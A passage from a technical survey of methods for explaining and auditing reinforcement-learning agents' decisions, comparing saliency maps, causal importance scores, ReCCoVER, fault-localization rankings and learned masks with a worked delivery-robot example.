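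Total effects help explain where an action came from, but they can hide a misleading feature. Suppose the causal graph for the robot has an arrow from the stairs to the floor marking, because someone painted the markings to lead away from the stairs. Moving the stairs in the model then flips the marking, and the robot turns the other way. The stairs get a high importance and the robot appears to avoid them, even though it follows the marking and ignores the stairs. The direct effect is better for detecting this problem, because if the stairs move and the marking stays the same, the robot's action doesn't change. A causal model can calculate both effects, and a large difference between them is worth investigating.

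Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise the more basic objection that saliency maps identify influential pixels but not which objects or relations in a game the agent responds to. They collected 46 claims about agents' behavior from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents trained to play Atari games, using versions of the games that let an experimenter change the game's state instead of editing pixels.

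In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which seems to support the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, keeping the tunnel intact. If the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed at about the same strength, but it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right.

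In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The agent earned less reward in all four cases, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. Changes in reward and changes in saliency were only weakly correlated, with correlations from 0.041 to 0.274. A third hypothesis, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, also failed, because moving salient enemies nearer or farther had almost no effect on their saliency.

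The displayed score is the kind of feature a reviewer should worry about, because an agent shouldn't need it to avoid enemies. The saliency map highlighted the score, but it looked much the same whether or not the changes did serious harm, and measuring that harm required an intervention. Some of the loss may have come simply from showing the network unfamiliar screens. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses, which then need to be tested by experiment. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't address this problem, because their agents receive a short list of named features instead of pixels.

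### A car, a card game and a lunar lander

One of Wang and colleagues' test cases is a car that has to cover a fixed distance as fast as possible and stop exactly at the end. Its state consists of its speed, the distance from the start and the distance left. The policy accelerates as hard as it can until the distance left falls to $v_{\max}^2/(2e_{\max})$, where $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $e_{\max}$ the strongest acceleration, and then brakes as hard as it can. (The paper prints the inequality in this rule the wrong way round, but its text describes the rule correctly.)

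The action-based importance of the distance left, the distance from the start and the previous step's distance from the start peaked at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, where the car switches from accelerating to braking. Speed scored zero throughout because the rule uses the top speed, not the current speed. A saliency map would have given the distance from the start zero throughout, because the policy uses only the distance left. Wang and colleagues count their non-zero score as an advantage, since the distance already covered determines the distance left. For someone checking what the policy uses, that score is a drawback, for the same reason as in the stairs example.

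The height and width of the peak depend on $\delta$, which was 0.1 after scaling. The car has only two actions, so a feature scores above zero only if changing it by $\delta$ takes the car across the switching point. A larger $\delta$ can reach that point from farther away, which widens the peak, but the score is divided by $\delta$, so the peak is also lower. Scores calculated with different values of $\delta$ therefore can't be compared directly.

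In a simplified game of Blackjack, the agent decides whether to draw another card, given the sum of its hand, the dealer's visible card and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11. The recovered noise is easy to interpret here because it includes the luck of which card the player drew. The hand is crucial to the decision, but its action-based importance was zero at most steps because one point more or less rarely changes the action. The Q-based scores were more informative. They were highest at the first step, where the state was closest to the boundary between drawing and sticking. The ace scored highest at steps 2 and 5, where gaining or losing it would have changed the best action. When Wang and colleagues chained the graph over several steps, earlier actions had less influence on the last decision than later ones, while the influence of the hand and the dealer's card stayed level.

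Their largest test was Lunar Lander, with eight features and four actions. They fitted the functions by linear regression to 100 runs and examined one landing in detail. The scores had three peaks, which they interpret as phases of the landing:

- During free fall, up to about step 70, the craft's angle, its rotation and its sideways speed mattered most.
- From about step 70 to step 170, as the agent used the main engine to slow down, vertical speed became more important.
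- At touchdown, sideways position and speed were important, because the craft could still miss the landing zone.

The results were similar to those of a saliency map, except for the craft's position and angle, which also affect the action indirectly by affecting whether the legs touch the ground. This account of a landing is plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the peaks help anyone find a mistake, and they leave evaluations with people to future work.

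### Turning the vector into a flag

The importance vector explains an action someone has already chosen to ask about. Using it to choose states requires reducing it to a single number. The obvious candidates are its largest entry, its length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and the amount by which either exceeds its recent average, which would detect spikes like the car's. Features measured in different units must first be put on a common scale. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing all scores by the highest score of any feature at any step. This makes runs with different values of $\delta$ easier to compare, but it gives every run a peak of 1, even if the agent was never particularly sensitive to any feature.

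All three numbers measure how sensitive the action is, not how much is at stake. The table below gives invented importance vectors for the robot. An entry is 1 if switching that feature to its other setting changes the robot's action, and 0 if it doesn't.

| State | Floor marking | Door sensor | Speed | Largest entry | Length | True stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.01 |
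| B, junction by stairs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| C, skidding | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| D, repainted junction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| E, closing door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

All five states tie when ranked by the largest entry in their vectors. The open floor ranks first by vector length, although the choice of action matters least there. Real vectors will often have the same problem. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value switches most easily when its two best estimates are nearly equal, because a small change in a feature can then reverse their order. The action-based score therefore tends to be high where the Q-gap between those two actions is low.

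This is sometimes an advantage. The Q-gap missed the robot's mistake in D because the two estimates were nearly tied, but a flag for sensitive actions could catch it. However, the same flag would also mark many states like the open floor, where either action is fine.

The car shows the opposite error. Once it is well into braking, small changes to the features no longer alter its action, and the scores return to zero. But the stakes remain high long after the scores peak, because the rule leaves no margin for stopping and accelerating for a single step would make the car overshoot. Measuring those stakes requires changing the action instead of the features. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) does this by adding small random shifts to an agent's actions and tracing their effect on total reward.

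### How agents come to rely on misleading features

The vector adds information about the reason for an action to information about the stakes, which is most useful when the reason is bad. Agents can pick up misleading features from their own habits. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, describes "policy confounding", in which an agent's policy shapes what it observes and so creates correlations that don't hold outside its usual routes. He argues that training with the advantage function reduces the problem because it gives less weight to state-action pairs that the current policy already favors. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar fault in language-model agents, which learn to associate certain cues with certain tools and then call a tool because the cue is present rather than because the task requires it.

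Misleading features can severely reduce an agent's performance after training. In their survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight features to CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. These features revealed the best action during training but were random noise in the test. In three versions of the task, agents that received them earned average returns of 416 to 490 under training conditions but only 14 to 23 in the test. Agents that never received them did equally well in both conditions. The researchers knew which features to remove, but a reviewer usually has to find them.

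### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, propose a four-step test for whether an agent relies on misleading features, which they call "causal confusion", before it is deployed. They give the example of a medical system that learns that arm pain goes with heart attacks and then recommends emergency care for a minor arm injury. Arm pain is misleading when the patient has a heart attack but necessary for treating an injured arm, so the test has to be applied to one state at a time.

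1. Find the critical states, which Gajcin and Dusparic define as local maxima of the value function. A state qualifies if its value is higher than that of every state the agent can reach from it with one action.
2. Train a second network that contains a separate policy for each of several subsets of the features. In each training episode, the program picks a subset at random and hides the other features from the network.
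3. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a different value. Keep an altered state only if its novelty, $1/\sqrt{n}$, exceeds a cut-off, where $n$ is the number of times the agent visited that state in the recorded runs. With the cut-off of 0.9 that they used, this leaves only states the agent visited at most once.
4. Start the original policy and each of the subset policies from the altered state and let them run for a few steps. If one of the subset policies earns far more than the original, flag the critical state and recommend that subset of features.

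The comparison with other policies is needed because altering a feature can make the task itself harder, for example by moving the goal out of reach. In that case every policy does badly, so the original policy's failure isn't evidence against it. But if a policy without access to the feature succeeds where the original fails, the feature probably caused the failure.

Gajcin and Dusparic planted a misleading feature in each of two small grid worlds. In the first, a taxi picks up a passenger and takes them to their destination. They added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and scrambled the real destination during training so that the agent learned to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states, all of them just before a pick-up or a drop-off, and tested an average of 8.81 altered versions of each. It flagged four states where the taxi was about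 to drop off its passenger, one for each possible destination. It flagged no pick-ups, because the agent doesn't need to know the destination to pick up a passenger.

In the second world, a car has to stop at a red light behind another vehicle. Gajcin and Dusparic scrambled the color of the light during training, which produced an agent that copied the vehicle in front. ReCCoVER found two critical states, one at the light and one just before the goal. It flagged the state at the light because the agent drove through a red light when the other vehicle did. Gajcin and Dusparic then retrained the agent in each world to use the recommended features in the affected states, and ReCCoVER flagged none of the retrained agents' states.

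The flags matched the planted faults, which is better evidence than a plausible-looking explanation, but the test was easy. Gajcin and Dusparic trained policies for only four of the 32 possible feature subsets in the taxi world and three of 64 in the traffic world, and both sets included a subset without the misleading feature. They also examined the critical states and the flagged environments by hand. They describe the work as exploratory and did not try the method on an agent that had learned to rely on a misleading feature by itself.

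Their definition of a critical state is also narrower than it looks. A state's value is the expected reward at the next step plus the discounted value of the next state. If no reward is due at the next step and values are never negative, a state can't be worth more than every state that might follow it. The definition therefore mostly covers states just before the agent collects a reward, such as the moment before a drop-off. For the delivery robot, whose only reward comes at the end of a successful delivery, neither the junctions nor the closing door would qualify. Near-collisions may not qualify either, although Gajcin and Dusparic mention them as situations where a wrong decision is especially risky. The other three steps don't depend on how the states were chosen, so they can be applied to high-stakes states instead.

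### Checking the junctions and the door

For the robot, the idea behind the test is to change a feature of the world and issue a warning if the robot's action changes but the better action stays the same. The table applies this rule to the three high-stakes states.

| State | Change to the world | Robot's action | Better action | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, junction by stairs | repaint the marking to lead right | left, then right | left both times | yes |
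| D, repainted junction | repaint the marking to lead left | right, then left | left both times | yes |
| E, closing door | keep the door open | wait, then go | wait, then go | no |

In B, the robot's chance of success falls from 0.98 to 0.10 when the marking changes, while a robot that couldn't see the marking would keep turning left. The check therefore flags B even though the robot currently acts correctly there. Measures of stakes and of risk under the policy can't provide this warning. It is a false alarm if the reviewer wants a list of the robot's past mistakes, but not if they want a list of states where a fault could cause a failure.

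In D, changing the marking corrects the mistake and raises the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.95. ReCCoVER would probably discard this altered state, because it looks just like the junctions the robot saw in training. ReCCoVER might still flag D after altering some other feature, such as the speed, since the marking would still mislead the robot. Running the comparison on the original state as well would be simpler, because there the robot turns right and a policy that can't see the marking turns left.

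The result in E depends on changing the door itself, not just the sensor reading. If the reading is "open" while the door is closing, the robot goes and its chance of success falls to 0.30. A policy that lacked the sensor and had learned to always wait at doors would do much better, so ReCCoVER would wrongly flag the sensor as misleading. Changing the state of the game and letting the observation follow, as Atrey and colleagues do, avoids this error.

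The rule also needs a minimum loss. On the open floor (A), repainting the marking changes the robot's action but not which action is better, so without one the rule would issue a warning over a difference of 0.01. ReCCoVER avoids such warnings by requiring that another policy do much better.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a real example of why records of failures are not enough. A robot arm had learned from human demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out horizontally unless another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull had appeared together with a white background, and with that background the arm often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, which made that book fall. The arm succeeded only 44% of the time. A method that trained classifiers to tell failed states from successful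 ones appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when they happened, rather than to the background. Another method traced the failures to the demonstrations that had caused them, and rebalancing the training data accordingly raised the success rate to 84%.

### When the causal model is wrong

The accuracy of the importance vector depends on the causal model. If the graph lacks an arrow, an intervention can produce an impossible state, such as one where the car is farther from the start but the distance left has not shrunk. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate model biases the scores, and suggest reporting the model's uncertainty along with them.

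Wang and colleagues learn the action's function from recorded runs, but the robot's training runs look the same whether it is following the marking or avoiding the stairs, so the estimated importance of the marking could be anything from zero to its true value. When the policy itself is available, giving it altered inputs and recording what it does solves this problem. The fitted model is then needed only for the relations between features.

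The assumption of additive noise can also fail, especially for features with only a few possible values. Suppose the position of the stairs is +1 for right and −1 for left, and in the fitted equation the marking signal equals the noise minus that position. In D, both the stairs and the marking are +1, so the recovered noise is 2. If the stairs move to the left, the model predicts a marking signal of $1 + 2 = 3$, which no marking can produce. Wang and colleagues note that other kinds of model can replace additive noise, but they did not test any.

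Images are a further obstacle because a camera picture has thousands of pixels that depend on each other in complicated ways. Wang and colleagues expect their models to work poorly on such images. ReCCoVER has a similar problem because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, and 30 features give more than a billion. Someone therefore has to turn the picture into a short list of meaningful features first. If the floor marking isn't on that list, a test that uses the list can't identify it as the problem.

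Tests of causal explanations do not always measure what a reviewer needs. In another of their studies, da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then scored each feature by how strongly it affected that prediction. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, the scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did. Random scores are a very weak comparison, and stability alone proves little. A method that always gave every feature the same score would be perfectly stable. The scores also measure how features affect the physics of the task, not the agent's decisions. The pole's angle gets the highest score because it affects how the pole moves, and it could score highest even if the agent ignored it.

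*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need to know the graph in advance. It estimates the effect of every feature on every other feature from recorded runs, controlling for the rest, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. In a strategy game with 14 features, this took half a second, compared with 7 and 21 seconds for two older algorithms. The resulting models predicted the agent's actions correctly 88.7% of the time in Lunar Lander and 86.0% in the strategy game, compared with 85.1% and 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, the decision tree did better, with 94.1% against 91.4%.

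They also asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next in a match. The players gave eight correct answers out of eight with the causal model, and four out of eight with conventional feature scores and access to earlier moments of the match. Zhang and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because the study was too small for a statistical comparison. The method still relies on experts to choose the features, and it assumes that these include every variable that matters. It also can't separate two features that always change together in the recorded runs, as the marking and the stairs did in the robot's training.

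## Ranking decisions by replacing them

A causal model of an agent's decisions requires someone to supply a list of meaningful features. A simpler experiment requires only a simulator. The experimenter lets the agent run, replaces its action in some states with a different one, and compares how the runs end. Because this method doesn't use the agent's internals or value estimates, it can expose mistakes that those estimates don't reflect. However, it requires many runs, and the results depend on what replaces the agent's action.

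### Mutant runs and their four counts

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies spectrum-based fault localization, a software testing technique, to an agent's decisions instead of lines of code. In software testing, a tester runs a program on many inputs and records which lines each run executes. Lines executed mostly in failed runs are suspicious, so the programmer checks them first.

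They first choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action, and a condition that divides runs into passes and failures. In their experiments, a run passed if its total reward reached a minimum, usually set so that there were plenty of passes and failures. For a self-driving car, they suggest "continue driving forwards" as the default action and not crashing as the condition for a pass.

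The program then generates "mutant" runs. When the agent first enters a state during a run, the program decides at random whether to mutate that state, with a probability of 0.4 in CartPole and 0.2 in the other tasks. That decision holds for the rest of the run. The agent takes the default action in mutated states and follows its policy everywhere else. If the mutation rate is too high, almost every run fails, and if it is too low, many states go untested.

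Each state receives four counts, which cover only the runs that visited it:

- $a_{ep}$: the agent kept its own action and the run passed
- $a_{ef}$: the agent kept its own action and the run failed
- $a_{np}$: the agent took the default action and the run passed
- $a_{nf}$: the agent took the default action and the run failed

Pouget and colleagues tried four formulas for turning these counts into a score. One of them, called Ochiai, is

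$$\frac{a_{ef}}{\sqrt{(a_{ef}+a_{nf})(a_{ef}+a_{ep})}}$$

With the counts defined as above, this score is highest where keeping the agent's action goes with failure. That is what a programmer wants when looking for a bug, but Pouget and colleagues wanted to find the decisions that matter most for passing. Ranking those first requires swapping passes and failures:

$$\frac{a_{ep}}{\sqrt{(a_{ep}+a_{np})(a_{ep}+a_{ef})}}$$

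The table applies both versions to the delivery robot. It assumes that 1,000 runs reach each state, that the robot keeps its own action in 800 of them and takes the other action in 200, and that the results match the true probabilities exactly. The program mutates nothing else in these runs.

| State | Own action: passed, failed | Other action: passed, failed | Ochiai for failure | Ochiai for success |
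|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 792, 8 | 196, 4 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| B, junction by stairs | 784, 16 | 20, 180 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| C, skidding | 120, 680 | 24, 176 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| D, repainted junction | 160, 640 | 190, 10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| E, closing door | 776, 24 | 60, 140 | 0.07 | 0.95 |

For example, the score for success in B is $784/\sqrt{804 \times 800} \approx 0.98$. The success version ranks B and E highest and D last. With only two flags, it therefore misses D, the robot's only mistake, which the failure version ranks first.

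Ochiai also partly reflects how often runs pass whatever the robot does. The open floor scores 0.89 for success and the skid scores 0.82 for failure, although the choice hardly matters in either state. Tarantula, another of the four formulas, handles this better. Let $F = a_{ef}/(a_{ef}+a_{nf})$ be the share of failed runs in which the agent kept its action, and $P = a_{ep}/(a_{ep}+a_{np})$ the same share among passed runs. The Tarantula score is $F/(F+P)$, which equals 0.5 if keeping the action makes no difference. The robot's scores are 0.68 in D, 0.49 in C, 0.45 in A, 0.14 in E and 0.08 in B. Only D, the repainted junction, is above 0.5, and the skid is close to neutral.

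### Grouping similar states

In a task with continuous measurements or images, the agent may never see the same state twice, so the counts would stay at zero or one. Pouget and colleagues therefore grouped similar states and gave each group a single score. In CartPole, they rounded the measurements and ignored whether the pole leaned left or right. For Atari games, they cropped each image, converted it to grayscale, shrank it to 18 by 14 pixels and reduced the number of brightness levels.

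How states are grouped affects which decisions rank as important. Leaving out the direction of the floor marking would merge junctions B and D. Adding their counts gives a success rate of 59% with the robot's own action and 52.5% with the other one. The merged group would look almost unimportant, although the robot's decision nearly always saves the delivery at one junction and usually ruins it at the other. Even a suitable grouping hides some differences between states, so it is worth checking a few individual states from each high-scoring group.

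For Breakout, Pouget and colleagues also built a grouping from the positions of the ball and paddle. With this grouping, the agent regained 90% of its performance by using its own policy in 41% of steps, compared with 54% under the general grouping of pixels. However, it needed 40% of the groups, compared with 10% under the pixel grouping.

### The pruned-policy test

To test a ranking, Pouget and colleagues build a "pruned" policy, which follows the agent's policy in the top-ranked states and takes the default action everywhere else. They start with the default action in every state, restore the agent's actions in order of rank, and measure how soon performance recovers. If the ranking is good, performance should recover after few states are restored.

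In CartPole, the agent regained 90% of its original performance with its original policy restored in 31% of states, compared with 65% under a random ranking. In Pong, it needed 21% of states, compared with 79%. Even when few states are restored, the agent may still use the original policy most of the time if it visits those states often. Pouget and colleagues therefore also report the share of steps in which the pruned policy used the original one. This was 22% in CartPole and 42% in Pong, compared with 69% and 78% under a random ranking.

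The method did not regain 90% of performance in six of 23 Atari games: Alien, BankHeist, Boxing, ChopperCommand, RoadRunner and YarsRevenge. In Boxing, performance reached only 30% of the original because 75% of the states the agent visited had never come up during ranking. The pruned policy takes the default action in such states, even when it uses the original policy in every ranked state. In nine of the other 17 games, the agent needed its original policy in more than 90% of steps, so the pruned policies behaved much like the originals.

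The published results also slightly overstate performance, because at each point they use whichever of the four formulas did best, which a reviewer would not know in advance. Performance doesn't always improve as more decisions are restored, since restoring one can send the agent into states where it still takes the default action and then fails. Pouget and colleagues therefore report the best performance reached by restoring decisions in a given share of states or fewer.

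### What replaces the action

When Pouget and colleagues used random actions as the default instead of repeating the previous action, their ranking still required restoring the original policy in fewer states than a random ranking did, in every task where performance recovered. They conclude that their findings do not depend on the choice of default, but the size of the effect changed considerably in some tasks. The share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 42% to 96% in Pong. In Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid, the agent no longer regained 90% of its performance.

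The choice of default action matters more for someone looking for a particular fault. If the default is to turn left, replacing the robot's action changes nothing at the junction by the stairs (B), where it turns left anyway, but raises its chance of success at the repainted junction (D) by 0.75. If the default is to turn right, the test finds a difference of 0.88 in B and none in D, because a default that matches the agent's mistake can't reveal it. Random actions avoid this problem, but they are often much worse than what a sensible alternative policy would do, so they can make an ordinary decision look important.

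### The causal effect of a decision

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, replace the counts with a direct comparison of expected returns. They define the causal effect of taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$C(s,a) = V_{\pi,a}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}}\big[V_{\pi,a'}(s_0)\big]$$

Here $s_0$ is the run's starting state, and $V_{\pi,a}(s_0)$ is the expected return if the agent takes $a$ at the moment in question and follows its policy $\pi$ at all other times. The second term is the average of this return over randomly drawn actions.

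McNamee and Chockler tested their ranking with pruned policies on twenty small grids in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Overall, it performed about as well as the fault-localization ranking. They call the work preliminary and argue that their measure is more direct and easier to interpret.

Similar results are expected because the mutant runs are already a randomized experiment, in which a random draw determines whether the agent keeps its action. Subtracting the pass rate with the default action from the pass rate with the agent's own action therefore also estimates a causal effect. In B, this gives $784/800 - 20/200 = 0.88$. The methods differ mainly in what replaces the action and whether other decisions in the same run also change.

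For flagging states, it is better to measure a replacement's effect from the state itself than from the start of the run, because this separates how harmful the decision is from how often it comes up. If only one delivery in 100 passes the repainted junction, and the replacement applies only there, its effect measured from the start is a hundredth of its effect measured from the junction.

### When the agent's decision does harm

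The next table gives the robot's causal effects from each state, relative to an action chosen uniformly at random. For B and D, these effects equal the losses from one random action under Grushin and colleagues' measure.

| State | Causal effect | Rank, highest first | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open floor | 0.005 | 4 | 5 |
| B, junction by stairs | 0.44 | 1 | 1 |
| C, skidding | 0.015 | 3 | 4 |
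| D, repainted junction | −0.375 | 5 | 2 |
| E, closing door | 0.335 | 2 | 3 |

The harmful decision again comes last in descending order, below the open floor. This order is useful for finding the decisions that earn the agent its reward, but a safety flag has to use the effect's size or sign. With two actions, the size is always half the stakes, so ranking by size marks B and D, as stakes did. Flagging only negative effects marks D alone, which gives a precision and recall of 1 for the robot's mistakes.

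That perfect score depends on knowing the true probabilities. With 100 rollouts for the robot's action and 100 for the random one, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.05 in the skid and 0.06 in D. The estimate for D would almost certainly be negative. The estimate for the skid would also be negative more than a third of the time, even though the true effect is slightly positive. Over a long run with many unimportant decisions, flagging every negative estimate would raise many false alarms. The flag should require an estimate that is below zero by clearly more than its margin of error.

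Rollouts also take time, so Grushin and colleagues stop them after a fixed number of steps $h$. If the change in reward has the same distribution at every step, the expected share of the effect they miss is $\gamma^h$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ they need 459 steps to keep it below 1%. This assumption fails for the delivery robot, which earns its only reward at the end, so stopping its rollouts before then would miss the effect completely.

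When there are more than two actions, a mistake doesn't always have a negative causal effect. Suppose the actions in a state have success probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, and the agent takes the one with 0.50. The average is also 0.50, so the causal effect is zero, and neither its size nor its sign shows the mistake. Comparing the agent's action with the best alternative gives a difference of −0.45. This comparison requires separate rollouts for every action, which can take a lot of computation, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

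### Asking about a particular outcome

Another way to deal with the sign is to choose the outcome of interest explicitly. Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of a Reinforcement Learning agent via action importance evaluation*, score each action in a recorded run, which they call a history, against a predicate, a statement about a state that is either true or false. It might be "the agent has reached its goal" or "a collision occurs". The score for predicate $d$ is

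$$\mathrm{imp}_d(s,a) = u_d(s,a) - \underset{a' \neq a}{\mathrm{avg}}\; u_d(s,a')$$

where $u_d(s,a)$ is the probability that $d$ holds $k$ steps later if the agent takes $a$ and then follows its policy. By default, $k$ is the length of the recorded run. The average covers only the other actions, so with $m$ actions the score is $m/(m-1)$ times the effect against a uniformly random action.

With "the delivery fails" as the predicate, the scores are 0.75 in D, −0.01 in A, −0.03 in C, −0.67 in E and −0.88 in B. D, the repainted junction, now ranks first and is the only state with a positive score. If the predicate were "the delivery succeeds", every sign would flip and D would be last again.

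Such a score can also identify a near miss. In the game Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice, moving in its chosen direction with probability 0.6 and slipping to either side with probability 0.2 each. In one five-step run, the agent chose a move that had at least a 60% chance of dropping it into a hole, but it slipped and survived. With "the agent falls into a hole" as the predicate, this move scored 0.315, while the other four scored between −0.323 and −0.119. A reviewer who checked only runs that ended in failure would have missed this move.

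Exact scores take a lot of computation because they require following every possible future. If each move can have three results, a run of 50 steps has $3^{50}$ possible futures, more than $10^{23}$. Saulières and colleagues prove that the calculation belongs to a class of counting problems for which researchers expect no efficient general method as runs get longer. They approximate the scores by following only the most likely result of each move for the last few steps. In the Frozen Lake run, this changed the risky move's score to between 0.301 and 0.467, depending on the number of simplified steps, but the move still stood out. Scores can also be estimated by sampling. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error of a probability is at most 0.016 however long the run is, though rare outcomes may not appear in the sample.

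*Backward explanation via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) presents a method for explaining long runs that works back from the end in short sections. The method finds the most important action in the last section and uses the state in which the agent took it to define a new predicate for the section before. In the paper's example, Bob is no longer hungry at the end of the day because he ate. He could eat because the fridge was full, so the method then looks for the action that filled it and finds his shopping trip.

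This should suit failures whose cause lies well before the crash, but the new predicates often become too narrow. In a game of Connect4, the second predicate described a single board position, and the most important action for reaching it scored only 0.003. Saulières and colleagues also warn that each step back adds another "possible cause of a possible cause". Both methods require the probabilities with which actions lead to new states, or at least a good approximation of them.

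How the papers describe negative scores also matters for safety. The 2023 paper calls an action with a negative score bad for achieving the predicate, whereas the 2024 paper calls it "not important". If the predicate is success, a reviewer who followed the 2024 paper would ignore the repainted junction.

### Decisions that matter only together

Suppose the robot brakes twice before a flight of stairs, and braking once is enough to stop it. Preventing either braking action alone doesn't change the outcome, so each has a causal effect of zero, even though the robot would go down the stairs if it didn't brake at all.

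Mutant runs partly detect this because they change several decisions at once. With a mutation rate of 0.2 and "do not brake" as the default, skipping the first braking action leads to a fall whenever the run also skips the second, which happens 20% of the time. Each action then has an effect of 0.20, far below the effect of skipping both. Grushin and colleagues' measure, which replaces several actions in a row, would also detect the problem if the two braking actions were next to each other, but not if many steps separated them.

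Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, look for such combinations directly. In one set of runs, the agent takes the default action in most states, and they record which of its own decisions remained in the successful runs. In a second set, the agent mostly follows its policy, and they record which decisions were replaced in the unsuccessful runs. They then give each state a weight in each recorded run and use principal component analysis to find groups of states whose weights vary together. They rank each group by the reward the agent earns when it follows its policy only in that group.

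In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, these groups recovered reward with fewer restored states than the fault-localization ranking, although in Bowling, restoring the most frequently visited states did better by this measure. Results in other games were mixed, and Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods. For a safety flag, the final ranking has the same drawback as the list of causal effects, since a group of decisions that jointly cause a crash would earn little reward and rank near the bottom. The second set of runs doesn't solve this, because it records decisions whose absence, rather than presence, is associated with failure. Later methods train a mask to choose which steps to replace instead of drawing them at random.

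### Recovering reward and finding failures

Regaining performance by restoring a few decisions is evidence that a ranking finds useful decisions, but it is little evidence of whether the ranking finds harmful ones. Suppose the delivery robot's five situations are equally common. The robot succeeds in 65.8% of deliveries with its own actions everywhere and in 57.4% with random actions in all five situations. Restoring its actions only in B and E, the top two in the descending list, gives 72.9%, which is better than the original robot because it now acts at random at the repainted junction. Restoring them only in B and D, the top two by size, gives 58.7%.

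If random actions count as 0% and the original robot as 100%, the first ranking recovers 185% of performance and the second 15%. The pruned-policy test therefore gives a much higher score to the ranking that misses the robot's mistake. A useful test for a safety flag would instead replace the agent's action in the flagged states. If the flag finds harmful decisions, the failure rate should fall, as it would at the repainted junction. This test would still miss high-stakes states where the agent currently acts well.

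Rare failures are even harder to catch. A state that comes up once in 10,000 runs has a 61% chance of never appearing in 5,000 mutant runs, assuming that mutations don't change how often it appears. Pouget and colleagues give states that never appear the lowest possible score. Leaving out a rare state barely changes average reward, so the ranking can pass the test even if the agent causes a serious accident in that state. Importance-driven testing, which builds on this kind of ranking, uses a model of the environment instead of relying only on sampled runs.

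Pouget and colleagues also compared a good CartPole agent, which earned the maximum reward of 200, with a weaker one that earned 97. The two took the same action in about 80% of the states ranked in the top 10% for the good agent, compared with 64% of all states. They suggest that agents learn to get the most important decisions right first. A reviewer who used this ranking to look for the weaker agent's mistakes would therefore see fewer disagreements between the agents in the flagged states than in randomly chosen ones.

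## Learned masks over recorded episodes

Finding the few decisions that matter takes many mutant runs, because each run replaces decisions at random. Since 2021, researchers have trained neural networks to score each step of an episode by how much it matters to the final reward. Some of these networks learn only from recordings. Others learn by overriding the agent's actions in a simulator, which gives more direct evidence of what caused the reward.

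### Predicting the return of an episode

In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues collected an agent's episodes and fitted an interpretable statistical model to predict each episode's final reward. In *AIRS* (2023), Yu, Guo and colleagues object that such a model shows which steps matter across all episodes, while someone debugging an agent needs to know what mattered in one run.

Their own model passes the states through a recurrent network, which summarizes each state together with the ones before it as $x_i$. It then predicts the final reward as

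$$\hat r = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \theta(x_i)\, g(x_i) + b$$

where $\theta$ and $g$ are neural networks that each give one number per step. The importance of a step is the size of its weight, $|\theta(x_i)|$. The weights depend on the summaries, so they differ from one episode to the next.

To test the scores, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's actions at the highest-scoring steps with random ones. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change from doing the same at randomly chosen steps. In simulated driving and three security tasks, AIRS achieved a higher ratio than the seven alternatives. But when they replaced 30% of the driving steps, the ratio fell below 1 for every method, probably because a car that drives at random for that long crashes no matter when the random driving begins.

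A model that predicts the return finds states that reveal the outcome, but a different action in those states might not change it. For the delivery robot, such a model could rely heavily on the skid (C) because a failure usually follows, even though no action there would help much. In AIRS, the weight of a step can also reflect something that happened earlier, because the summary includes the previous states.

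Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, apply the same idea to video, without any record of the agent's actions. One network, $G$, predicts the return $y$ from the frames $s$. A second network gives each frame a number between 0 and 1, and multiplying the frames by these numbers, $m$, fades out the ones that score low. Training the second network minimizes

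$$\lambda_s L\big(G(s \circ m), y\big) + \lambda_r \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_v L\big(G(s \circ (1-m)), y\big)$$

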